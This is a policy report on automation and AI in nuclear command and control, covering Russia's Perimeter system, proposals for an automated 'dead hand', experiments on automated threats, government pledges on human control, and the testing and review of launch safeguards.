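| Pakistan | A council that the prime minister chairs; the army's real influence is uncertain | Codes, according to Pakistani officials (uncertain) | Probably |

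Britain's missiles have no coded lock, so a submarine crew acting together could launch without a code from London. The Royal Navy relies instead on its officers and procedures, much as the US Navy did until the 1990s. Each prime minister also writes the submarine commanders a letter with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays sealed in a safe on board. The prime minister has to write it without knowing what the attack will be like, and the commander has to judge whether the government has been destroyed. But the arrangement lets Britain retaliate after losing its leaders without giving a computer any part in the decision.

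Russia may require at least two leaders to authorise a nuclear launch, whereas the US president can do so alone. The Russian president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase called a Cheget. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) writes that the system permits nuclear use only when a code arrives from at least two of the three. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025), an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, considers it almost certain that a Soviet leader could not order a launch alone, but he finds no reliable information about who else had to agree.

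China, India and Pakistan have traditionally relied more on storing warheads separately from missiles. Like keeping bombers unloaded, this is a very good barrier against software, but states tend to give it up as their forces grow. The first Soviet long-range missiles stood on duty without warheads, which a special branch of the defence ministry would have had to fetch and fit. When the Soviet Union put missiles in silos in the later 1960s, that branch installed the warheads in advance and handed the armed missiles to their crews. A missile submarine on patrol also has to carry its warheads, and both China and India now have such submarines.

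North Korea has come closest to announcing an automatic response. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands those forces. The law does not mention a computer, and the phrase may only describe standing orders to officers, which would delegate the decision to people.

### How Perimeter was supposed to work

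From the late 1960s, Soviet planners intended to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. This plan would fail if the attack killed the leaders or cut their links to the missiles. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, was a backup for that situation. Published accounts differ in places, but together they describe these steps:

1. **Leaders enable the system.** During a suspected attack, they send a "preliminary command". Until then the launch equipment is physically unable to carry out an order.
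2. **Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.** They measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure.
3. **The system checks whether the leadership can still communicate.** If the links work, the leaders keep control.
4. **If the links are dead, authority passes to a reserve command post.** Officers there work in a protected bunker.
5. **The command post launches command rockets.** These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

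The command rocket, the 15A11, was a modified long-range missile. Its flight tests began in 1979, according to missilery.info, a website on missile history. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry, says the system entered service in 1986. Podvig explains that the rockets could send the order straight to individual silos, bypassing every level of command in between. The officers in the missile control centres would not have had to turn a key or even be alive, so the last human act in this chain could only happen in the bunker.

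Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on command systems, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Perimeter was meant to prevent a mistaken launch (Thompson, 2009). He explained that leaders who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait. Nothing would follow if the radar had picked up a flock of geese, and the country could still retaliate if the warning was real and the leaders were killed. Explosions on one's own soil are also far easier to confirm than distant launches.

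Podvig's account of the wider Soviet procedure supports this. Leaders could send the preliminary command without committing themselves to war, because it was not a launch order. They would then normally have waited for confirmed explosions. They could also have chosen not to respond, and might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which fits the explanation that the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. A secret doomsday machine is useless as a deterrent, as Dr. Strangelove complains in Kubrick's film, but a secret backup can still persuade its owners that they do not have to fire first.

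### Did a person keep the last decision?

In Thompson's account of Perimeter, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes at length, whoever was on duty in the bunker would have decided whether to launch. That person might have been a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Journalists have often described the system as fully automatic. The Moscow Times (2020), for example, referred to reports that it would trigger missile launches by itself.

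According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, in which the reserve command post would launch once all the conditions held, perhaps with no human in the loop. The Soviet Union would have switched it on during a period of high tension and told its adversary. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated that way. The disagreement may therefore exist partly because some accounts describe a proposal as if it had gone into service.

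The documents are better evidence than the rumours, but Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary and that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers in the bunker had. Their choice might also have been narrow. They would have known little except that nuclear weapons had exploded and that they had lost contact with Moscow, and they would have understood from their post that they were there to retaliate.

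Even so, a person could have recognised a case that the rules missed. If one nuclear weapon exploded in Moscow by accident, or terrorists set one off there, the sensors might detect the explosion just as contact with the leadership was lost. A machine that checked only those two conditions would start a war. An officer might ask why no other city had been hit and hold off launching.

Perimeter's present condition is less clear than its design. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reported only that experts thought it might still exist. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, General Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it existed and was on duty. The news agency Interfax later reported that Russia had modernised it, according to a translation in the blog post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed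 information that AI software forms the core of the system, but he attributes most claims about Perimeter to rumour.

Russia could also have changed the rules since Soviet times. Since 2020, its published nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, without waiting for explosions. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep opponents guessing, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same because the reasons for it haven't changed.

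### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that the United States needed its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. They worried that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a president too little time to respond. An enemy that believed it could kill the president and cut communications before any order went out might be tempted to try. A machine that would retaliate anyway would remove that temptation. They have since repeated the proposal.

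The concern is real, because weapons that survive an attack are of little use if nobody can order their launch. But it is a weaker argument for letting a machine launch them. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military commanders in various circumstances, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, and Britain has its letters of last resort. Retaliation also doesn't have to be complete to deter. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the assumption was that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

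A dead hand also adds the risk that it will launch by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government switches one on for a 30-day crisis, and that each day it has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch. Over the whole crisis, the chance is:

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

The machine makes nuclear war less likely only if it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack by more than the 0.3 percentage points of risk it adds. If the chance of an attack would otherwise be 2 per cent, the machine has to deter 15 per cent of attacks to break even. If it would otherwise be 0.2 per cent, the machine makes war more likely even if it deters every attack.

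An officer in the bunker who catches nine false triggers in ten would cut the chance of a mistaken launch to about 0.03 per cent. If the officer also refused one rightful order in ten, an attacker would still face a 90 per cent chance of retaliation by this route alone, and few governments would take that risk. Most of the benefit that Lowther and McGiffin want seems to be available without removing the person.

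The case for automation is stronger for a country with few weapons, no submarines that can hide and an enemy nearby, because its leaders might lose everything in one strike. But such a country would also have the least time to correct a mistake and often the poorest sensors.

### Could automation make a threat more believable?

Perimeter was a defensive system, but a government could also automate launch to get its way in a crisis. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins if the other driver still has one. Handing the launch decision to a computer might have the same effect, since fear of retaliation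 wouldn't stop a computer from launching.

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs). *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a scenario in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft on their way.

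Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment with 800 citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 other citizens in February 2024 and 117 MPs in October 2024. Each citizen read one version, while each MP read both in random order. The table shows how answers differed between the automated threat and the ordinary one.

| Group | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Belief that Russia would launch by accident |
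|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9 per cent | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No clear difference: about 39 per cent for both threats | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

Citizens in both groups found the automated threat more believable, but only the first group became clearly less willing to defy it. That group had also read a blunter description, which said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later versions left this out because a real system might let someone override the computer.

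The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they thought both threats equally likely to end in a nuclear strike but were more inclined to give way to the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so preferred to be safe. The MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was unprecedented. Nine points in a group of 117 is only ten or eleven people, so a second group might well answer differently.

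The experiment also made automation look more convincing than it would be in a real crisis, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. They had no time pressure, no advisers and nothing at stake. Few MPs are nuclear specialists, and few would take part in the decision. Even in the first group, between 42 and 47 per cent of citizens supported defying Putin, depending on the version. An automated threat can therefore change some minds in Britain about one scenario, which makes the temptation plausible but is not enough to predict that a government would yield.

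Automating the threat seemed to provoke little extra political backlash. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected the automated threat to make citizens more hostile to Russia and more supportive of military spending than the ordinary nuclear threat did, but they found no significant difference. In their earlier paper, they compared the automated threat with a vaguer one that did not mention nuclear weapons, and the automated threat did increase both hostility and support for military spending. Much of the backlash therefore probably comes from the threat of nuclear war itself.

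### Bluffs, errors and hackers

Because an opponent cannot see inside a command bunker, a leader could claim to have given up control while keeping it, either by leaving an announced automatic system switched off or by building in a hidden override. If a target thought the system had only a one in four chance of being real, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3 points in the first group would fall to about three. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that uncertainty can also frighten people, so a doubtful claim might still be useful. They also suggest that a state could make its claim more convincing with a public demonstration, although a demonstration that stopped short of a launch would prove little about the final step.

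An automatic threat can also start a war that both sides want to avoid. If NATO aircraft took off for an exercise and the sensors misread them as an attack, Putin could stop the launch only if he had kept an override, and an override would make the threat less convincing.

Automatic systems in other fields have failed faster than people could correct them. In 2010, automated trading programs erased roughly a trillion dollars in American stock market value within minutes. Prices recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be reversed. In 2018 and 2019, automatic flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX caused fatal crashes.

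AI Frontiers adds that a system fit to make nuclear decisions would have to withstand opponents manipulating its input data, which has always been very difficult for AI. The lack of real nuclear attacks to learn from is a problem mainly for machine learning. A dead hand with a few fixed rules needs no training data, and Schwartz and Horowitz think such rules are less opaque than a learned program. But the people who write the rules have to anticipate every situation in which the system should not launch.

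Hackers would have more to gain from breaking into an automatic launch system than one with crews, because no crew would be there to step in. An enemy might try to disable the system before attacking, or a third party might try to use it to start a war between two rival states.

### Would leaders give up the decision?

The Soviet choice to reject the automatic mode supports the argument in AI Frontiers that leaders guard their power too closely to give a machine the decision to launch. Soviet leaders faced a powerful enemy, worried about losing the chance to retaliate and had a working design for a backup, but they still did not let it fire by itself.

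Leaders may fear the decision to launch as much as they want to keep it. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which officers told the Soviet leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens. According to a general who attended, Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when they asked him to push a button, and he asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. A leader with that fear might refuse to let any machine launch, or might welcome one that spared him from having to do it himself.

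Governments may automate the steps before a launch decision without choosing to automate the decision itself. Ryabikhin reports that designers of the Soviet satellite warning system originally planned a visual channel, through which an operator would help judge a possible attack. They later removed it, arguing that highly qualified experts had written the automatic procedure, whereas an operator had less training and might be emotional. The system now raises the threat level by itself, and the operator can only argue through a separate channel that the warning is wrong.

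Such steps are easier for officials to accept than a machine that launches missiles, because each looks like a technical improvement. A state could take many of them without breaking any pledge about human control, and its leader could end up just confirming a conclusion that software had reached.

### What an interlock can do about delegation

An interlock cannot stop a state that is determined to remove it. An air gap or a launch key protects against people who lack permission to change the system, and a government can give its own engineers that permission. It can also leave the existing keys in place and bypass them. The builders of Perimeter kept the missile crews in place and added a second way to launch that did not need them.

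Physical controls can still slow the delegation of launch to a machine. Suppose a country has 50 launch control centres, each with keys that break a circuit, and its engineers can convert one centre a week. Converting them all would take nearly a year. If software already controlled the final step, a single update might remove the need for crews' approval at all 50 centres overnight. The slower conversion gives officers, lawmakers and later governments time to object, and a leader who panicked in a crisis could not finish it before the crisis was over.

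To let a machine launch, a state would need technicians to change the wiring, crews to learn new procedures and somebody to approve the money. Any of them might object or reveal the plan. In a country where leaking is dangerous, they might keep quiet, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret for years.

These advantages are greatest before a government has built an automatic route. Once the route exists, switching it on may take one command, as it would have with Perimeter, and the keys in the control centres no longer cause any delay.

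## What have governments promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's list of these statements, last reviewed in July 2026, includes none from Israel or North Korea. The promises differ in how much of the launch process they cover and how binding they are, and none requires an air gap or a physical interlock.

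### The statements from 2022 to 2026

The United States, Britain and France made the first joint promise in July 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. In that paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they pledged to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy.

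That October the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of American nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions. It specified that decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use were the president's. Former White House official Pranay Vaddi recalls that Britain and France adopted their versions after the American review, but the joint paper came out about three months earlier. Neither promise mentions AI, so both apply equally to a simple automatic system with a few fixed rules.

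In 2023 the United States tried to put similar words into an international declaration on military AI, but dropped them while seeking other countries' support. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons objected in private because they feared that a promise of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The words reappeared in the closing document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers endorsed that document.

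In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* quotes this statement from the American summary and reports that the Chinese summary echoed it. The White House told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, but that it was a win to get the same sentence into both governments' summaries.

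The US Congress added a provision on AI and nuclear weapons to its defence act for 2025. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The United States and Russia each restated its position in national reports for the 2026 NPT conference.

Russia's report, in an unofficial translation, describes human involvement and judgement as playing "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". Russian officials have resisted more exact wording, objecting in December 2024 to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. That month, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology had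 not been studied enough, a judgement about today's AI that he could revise.

### What the words cover

The table compares what each text covers. "Informing" means the work that leads up to a decision, such as assessing a missile warning, and "executing" means sending the order and firing the weapons.

| Text | Key words | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Executing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
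| US, British and French paper, July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | Yes | Yes, by the president | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" | No | Yes, by the president | Yes |
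| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| US report, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" | Yes | Yes, by the president | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | "a decisive role" for human judgement | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |

Suppose an AI program combines satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way and drafts a list of responses. The president picks one, and software sends the order straight to the missiles, which have no crews. A person decided to use nuclear weapons, so both governments could say this arrangement respects the Biden–Xi statement. But the arrangement would break the 2022 promises, which require people to control the critical steps before and after the president's choice.

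The 2022 wording also has gaps. Su and colleagues note that no state has fully explained which actions count as "critical". A government could say that a program that sorts warning data is merely useful, and that the officer who signs the assessment takes the critical action. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't resolve this, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition describes an operator who selects and authorises targets, not someone reading a missile warning. An officer who approved a program's conclusion after a two-second glance would arguably be in the loop, even though people in that position can be misled.

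It can also be hard to say when a leader decides to launch. A leader might switch on a dead hand during a crisis, and the machine might launch three days later. The government could claim that the leader decided by switching it on, and the Biden–Xi statement does not clearly exclude that reading. The 2022 texts do rule out such a launch, because they call for human involvement in executing the decision and no person would take part in that step.

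The Nuclear Posture Review covers decisions to start and to stop nuclear use, but it is similarly unclear whether each strike in between would count as a new decision. Vaddi imagines a president who approves a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and attack the targets themselves. No American nuclear weapon can do this now, and he was looking about 30 years ahead. His former colleague Chris McGuire is certain that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects commanders to delegate many later ones, perhaps some of them to AI.

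The United States has also shortened the wording of its promise. In 2022 it promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report leaves out those four words. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, and according to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesman has said that the policy has not changed. But a lawyer could argue that one person at each stage now satisfies a promise that used to require a person at every critical action.

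### Promises, policy and bans

Most of these texts are political statements. A later president or prime minister can abandon them without approval from a court or parliament, and other countries can only object. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) considers national policies inadequate because they can be changed in this way. He directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

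The provision in the defence act has a firmer basis, because a president cannot repeal it alone. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* opens with a "sense of Congress", which is an opinion, followed by a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of positive human actions in carrying out the president's decisions. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, claims that it keeps final authorisation "firmly under human control". Human control is certainly the aim, but the section provides no means of enforcing it, because it forbids nothing, withholds no money, requires no reports and sets no penalty.

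Vaddi thinks the phrase "positive human actions" goes further than the other American texts, suggesting that a commander in the field, as well as the president, would have to take part in carrying out an order. That reading would help protect the role of missile crews, but Congress did not state the requirement explicitly.

An enforceable ban would look more like the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2023. Su and colleagues describe it as a bill to prohibit using government funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Prosecuting a breach after a nuclear war would be useless, so a funding ban has to work earlier, by making it unlawful for the Pentagon to pay for such a system. The Arms Control Association's list includes Section 1638 but no such ban, so the bill had evidently not become law by July 2026.

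Congress has so far chosen to state a principle on nuclear launch rather than set a binding rule, though it has written binding rules on other technology into its defence acts. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the act for 2019 effectively stopped the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and that the act for 2026 bans DeepSeek, a Chinese AI product.

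### Does any text require an air gap or a key?

None of these texts requires an air gap, a physical interlock or a ban on AI in warning systems. The Nuclear Posture Review refers to "rigorous procedural and technical safeguards" against unauthorised launch but does not name them. In the 2022 joint paper, governments promise "persistent positive control" of the weapons, an equally general phrase.

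Section 1638 comes closest to covering physical controls. It seeks to protect both human action and "the validation of communications from command authorities", as when a missile crew compares an order with a sealed authenticator. The crew's current procedure clearly satisfies the section, but an officer clicking "approve" on a screen arguably would too, even though that is not an interlock. The keys and coded locks in American forces come from separate rules and designs, such as the Pentagon's requirement that a human enter the signal of intent. The government could weaken those rules without changing its stated commitment to human control.

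Section 1638 describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of "early warning networks" and does not ban it from warning systems. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be very helpful in detecting attacks. Strategic Command already uses AI widely. According to Kimball, its commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. Scharre and Depp (2026), two specialists in military technology, think the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority than other uses of AI, though work continues on uses such as cyber security for NC3.

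Kimball proposes that AI programs assisting warning and launch systems remain "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority", and that AI-assisted software be kept out of the choice of nuclear targets. The first rule would let a state use AI to analyse satellite data while preventing the program from sending an order, but the program could still mislead the president.

### What has followed

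On 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which command systems that include AI stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. This goes further than most existing promises because governments would have to put the principle into practice as well as affirm it. But the resolution only urges states to act, and it assumes that AI will be part of nuclear command. Kimball describes separate UN consultations on military AI as inconclusive.

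The 2026 NPT conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The American and Russian statements on human control therefore remain national positions rather than a shared commitment.

In Washington, later legislation has dealt mainly with military AI in general. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for 2026, and none of those they describe is about nuclear launch. Several could still affect it:

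- **A committee on advanced AI.** Senior Pentagon officials must propose safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision-making", among other policies, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The act gives them no staff or budget for the work.
- **Notice of exceptions.** The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons.
- **Assessment of AI systems.** The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but "major" means that at least 500 people in the department use the system in a year. A tool for a small group of warning officers could fall below that number.

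Congress had still not finished the defence act for 2027 in the autumn of 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. It would require the Pentagon to set procedures for identifying the commanders who authorise, supervise and end the use of force involving autonomous systems. A Senate committee approved more detailed rules, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

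The Pentagon's leaders have meanwhile been pressing for speed. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo covered military AI as a whole, and the promise on nuclear weapons still stood four months later.

The United States and China also agreed to talk further. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The dialogue could give the two governments a place to discuss what they mean by human control, but the announcement does not require either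 to change its nuclear forces.

### The case for loose wording

Vague promises are easier to agree on. China rarely discusses nuclear policy, and American officials worked for about two years to obtain a single sentence from it. If they had insisted on mentioning warning systems or launch equipment, they might well have got nothing. Modest scope also helped the American promise of 2022. McGuire recalls that it got into the review partly because Pentagon officials had bigger concerns.

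Secrecy is another reason for the loose wording. If a government listed every action it reserved for people, it would reveal how its command system works, and an enemy could use that information to plan an attack. Vaddi calls the way each country is bringing AI into its armed forces "a well-kept secret". Loose wording also lasts longer than technical wording, which AI developers could make obsolete within a year or two.

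Supporters hope a weak promise will be a start. Scharre and Depp call the Chinese statement "a valuable first step" and say much work remains. A public promise gives officials and lawmakers something to cite if a later government proposes to automate a launch.

### The case against it

Critics answer that a promise does not restrain governments if it is too vague to be clearly broken. Su and colleagues quote two specialists who think that, without standards to measure them by, such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". Two governments could both promise human control even if one keeps crews with keys at every missile and the other has a single official confirm what a computer recommends. The public might think the two arrangements are the same.

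Governments have also promised least about intelligence and warning work, where they are already adding AI. A pledge that covers only the final decision does not restrict those uses.

More governments accepted the principle of human control between 2022 and 2026, but the hoped-for stricter wording has not followed so far. No later national promise was stricter about warning and advice than the 2022 joint paper, and the Biden–Xi statement was much narrower. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

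The argument from secrecy is fairly strong for warning systems, because an enemy would want to know their weaknesses, but it is weaker for the last step before a launch. The United States has let journalists film inside its launch control centres and has told the public that two officers must turn their keys and switches together. It could promise to keep this kind of manual step without revealing anything new, and other governments could promise the same without describing their equipment. Governments would still have to persuade one another that the step existed.

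## How could anyone check that the separation holds?

A government has to be sure that its own launches require a human act before it can persuade a rival of this. The United States has four kinds of relevant checks, though officials designed some of them mainly to prevent accidents or to ensure that missiles fire.

| Check | What it examines | How often | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety certification | Whether a weapon system meets rules on safety, security and control | Before the system enters service and after significant changes | AI tools outside the weapon system |
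| Simulated launch tests | Whether crews and equipment carry out a valid order | Twice a year for Minuteman | Whether they would stop a false order |
| Independent security testing | Whether skilled testers can break in | Congress requires a yearly cyber assessment of the command system | Flaws the testers do not find or may not look for |
| Fail-safe reviews | The whole nuclear system, including warning | Periodically | Changes made after the review |

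### Certification and security testing

The Pentagon calls the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "nuclear surety". Hays describes it as an effort shared with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, and says it leaves no margin for error. To certify a system, officials compare its design and procedures with written standards. One standard forbids a weapon from storing its own signal of human intent, so a design in which software held that signal should fail certification.

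A check limited to the weapon system would miss a program that sorts satellite images for an intelligence agency, even if the program's output reaches the president. Hays also finds that responsibility for NC3 remains divided among several organisations, although Strategic Command formally leads the work. Each organisation could certify its own part without anyone examining the connections between the parts.

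Security testers look for what certification has overlooked by trying to break in. If they succeed, they have proved that a flaw exists. If they fail, they have proved much less, but two teams working separately can estimate how much they have missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so it seems to catch about 40 per cent of the flaws. If its eight are 40 per cent of the total, the total is:

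8 ÷ 0.4 = 20

Together the teams found 14 different flaws, so about six remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss the most obscure flaws. The method is also unreliable if the teams think alike. If both relied on the same AI program, their lists would overlap more and the estimate would fall, even though no flaws had been fixed.

### What a simulated launch measures

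Twice a year the Air Force runs a simulated launch of Minuteman missiles. Crews go through the whole procedure, including turning the keys, but the test stops just short of firing. Once a year the Air Force launches a test missile on a command from the E-6B aircraft.

Strategic Command's rules for such tests are in a June 2020 instruction, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under freedom of information law. Where feasible, a flight test should run from a practice launch message to the weapon's release. The armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything required within the time limit.

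The measure covers only valid messages, so it measures the "always" half of the always/never requirement. The steps that the services measure include checking the message's codes, and a crew that skipped the check should lose marks. But a crew that did the check and then accepted every message, whatever the result, could get a perfect score.

To measure the "never" half, testers would have to send false messages and count how many the crews accepted. They would need a lot of them. If crews rejected 300 in a row, the highest acceptance rate *p* that would still produce this record one time in 20 is given by:

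(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If crews faced ten false messages in each of two tests a year, collecting 300 results would take 15 years, and even then they might be accepting one false message in 100. Crews may well practise rejecting faulty messages in training simulators, where drills are easy to repeat. But an adversary would send the best forgery available, not a typical practice message, and crews' scores don't measure how well the command centre guards its codes.

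The tests of radio links have the same limitation. Strategic Command grades the E-6B's connection to the missile silos by colour, from green at 99 per cent to red below 96 per cent, but a link that worked every time would carry a false order as reliably as a true one. Peter Hayes, the Nautilus Institute's director, says these grades also don't measure whether data survives a cyber attack intact. He wants Strategic Command to add measures of how often authentication works, how often AI programs make mistakes, and which failures could affect several forces at once. He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

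Hayes finds gaps on the "always" side too. When Strategic Command calculates the chance that a warhead will reach its target, it leaves out the chance that the crew receives the order and carries it out. In his example, a missile works 90 per cent of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85 per cent of the time. The chance of both is about 77 per cent (0.90 × 0.85), but planners would use 90 per cent. He suspects that such figures make presidents more willing to use nuclear weapons. The instruction shows only what commanders measure, so his claim about presidents is conjecture.

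A peacetime test may also fail to show how the system would behave in a war. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, argued in 1987 that nobody could give a single meaningful probability that the command system's connections would work, because it would change from minute to minute as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and ground stations were destroyed. Hayes adds that operators would improvise, and that testing this realistically would undermine the strict procedures that prevent unauthorised launches. Shanahan considers exercises "crucial, yet insufficient" for similar reasons.

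A system can also work reliably for years without the people in charge fully understanding it. General John Hyten told Congress in 2019 that in 27 months as head of Strategic Command he had never lost contact with the nuclear force. He also said he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier with many different pathways. A commander in that position knows that orders get through, but would find it hard to rule out an unintended path for sending an order.

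### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of everything that is supposed to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Unlike a launch test, it starts from the requirement that weapons must never be used in these ways. It needs no treaty, because each nuclear-armed state can carry out its own, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, which sets out the views of its co-chairs, the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and the former senator Sam Nunn.

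Congress ordered a review of this kind in its defence act for 2022. The act required the defence secretary to charter an independent advisory committee to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the aim as finding practical ways to strengthen safeguards, including those against a false warning. Public accounts describe the committee's task but not its findings, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly it examined AI.

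In September 2026 Isabelle Williams made the case for a new generation of reviews in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She thinks AI may have undermined three assumptions behind earlier reviews:

- Systems behave largely as their designers intended.
- Human judgement remains central to decisions.
- Engineers can test a technology adequately before anyone relies on it.

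Williams also observes that AI spreads across many systems instead of arriving as one piece of hardware. It is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. Most people who build advanced models don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. A committee would therefore need both kinds of expertise and would have to follow AI's output well beyond the launch equipment.

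Her organisation campaigns for these reviews, and her article describes no case in which AI has weakened a nuclear safeguard. Her argument is still reasonable as a precaution, because a government cannot know whether its safeguards still work if it does not know where it uses AI.

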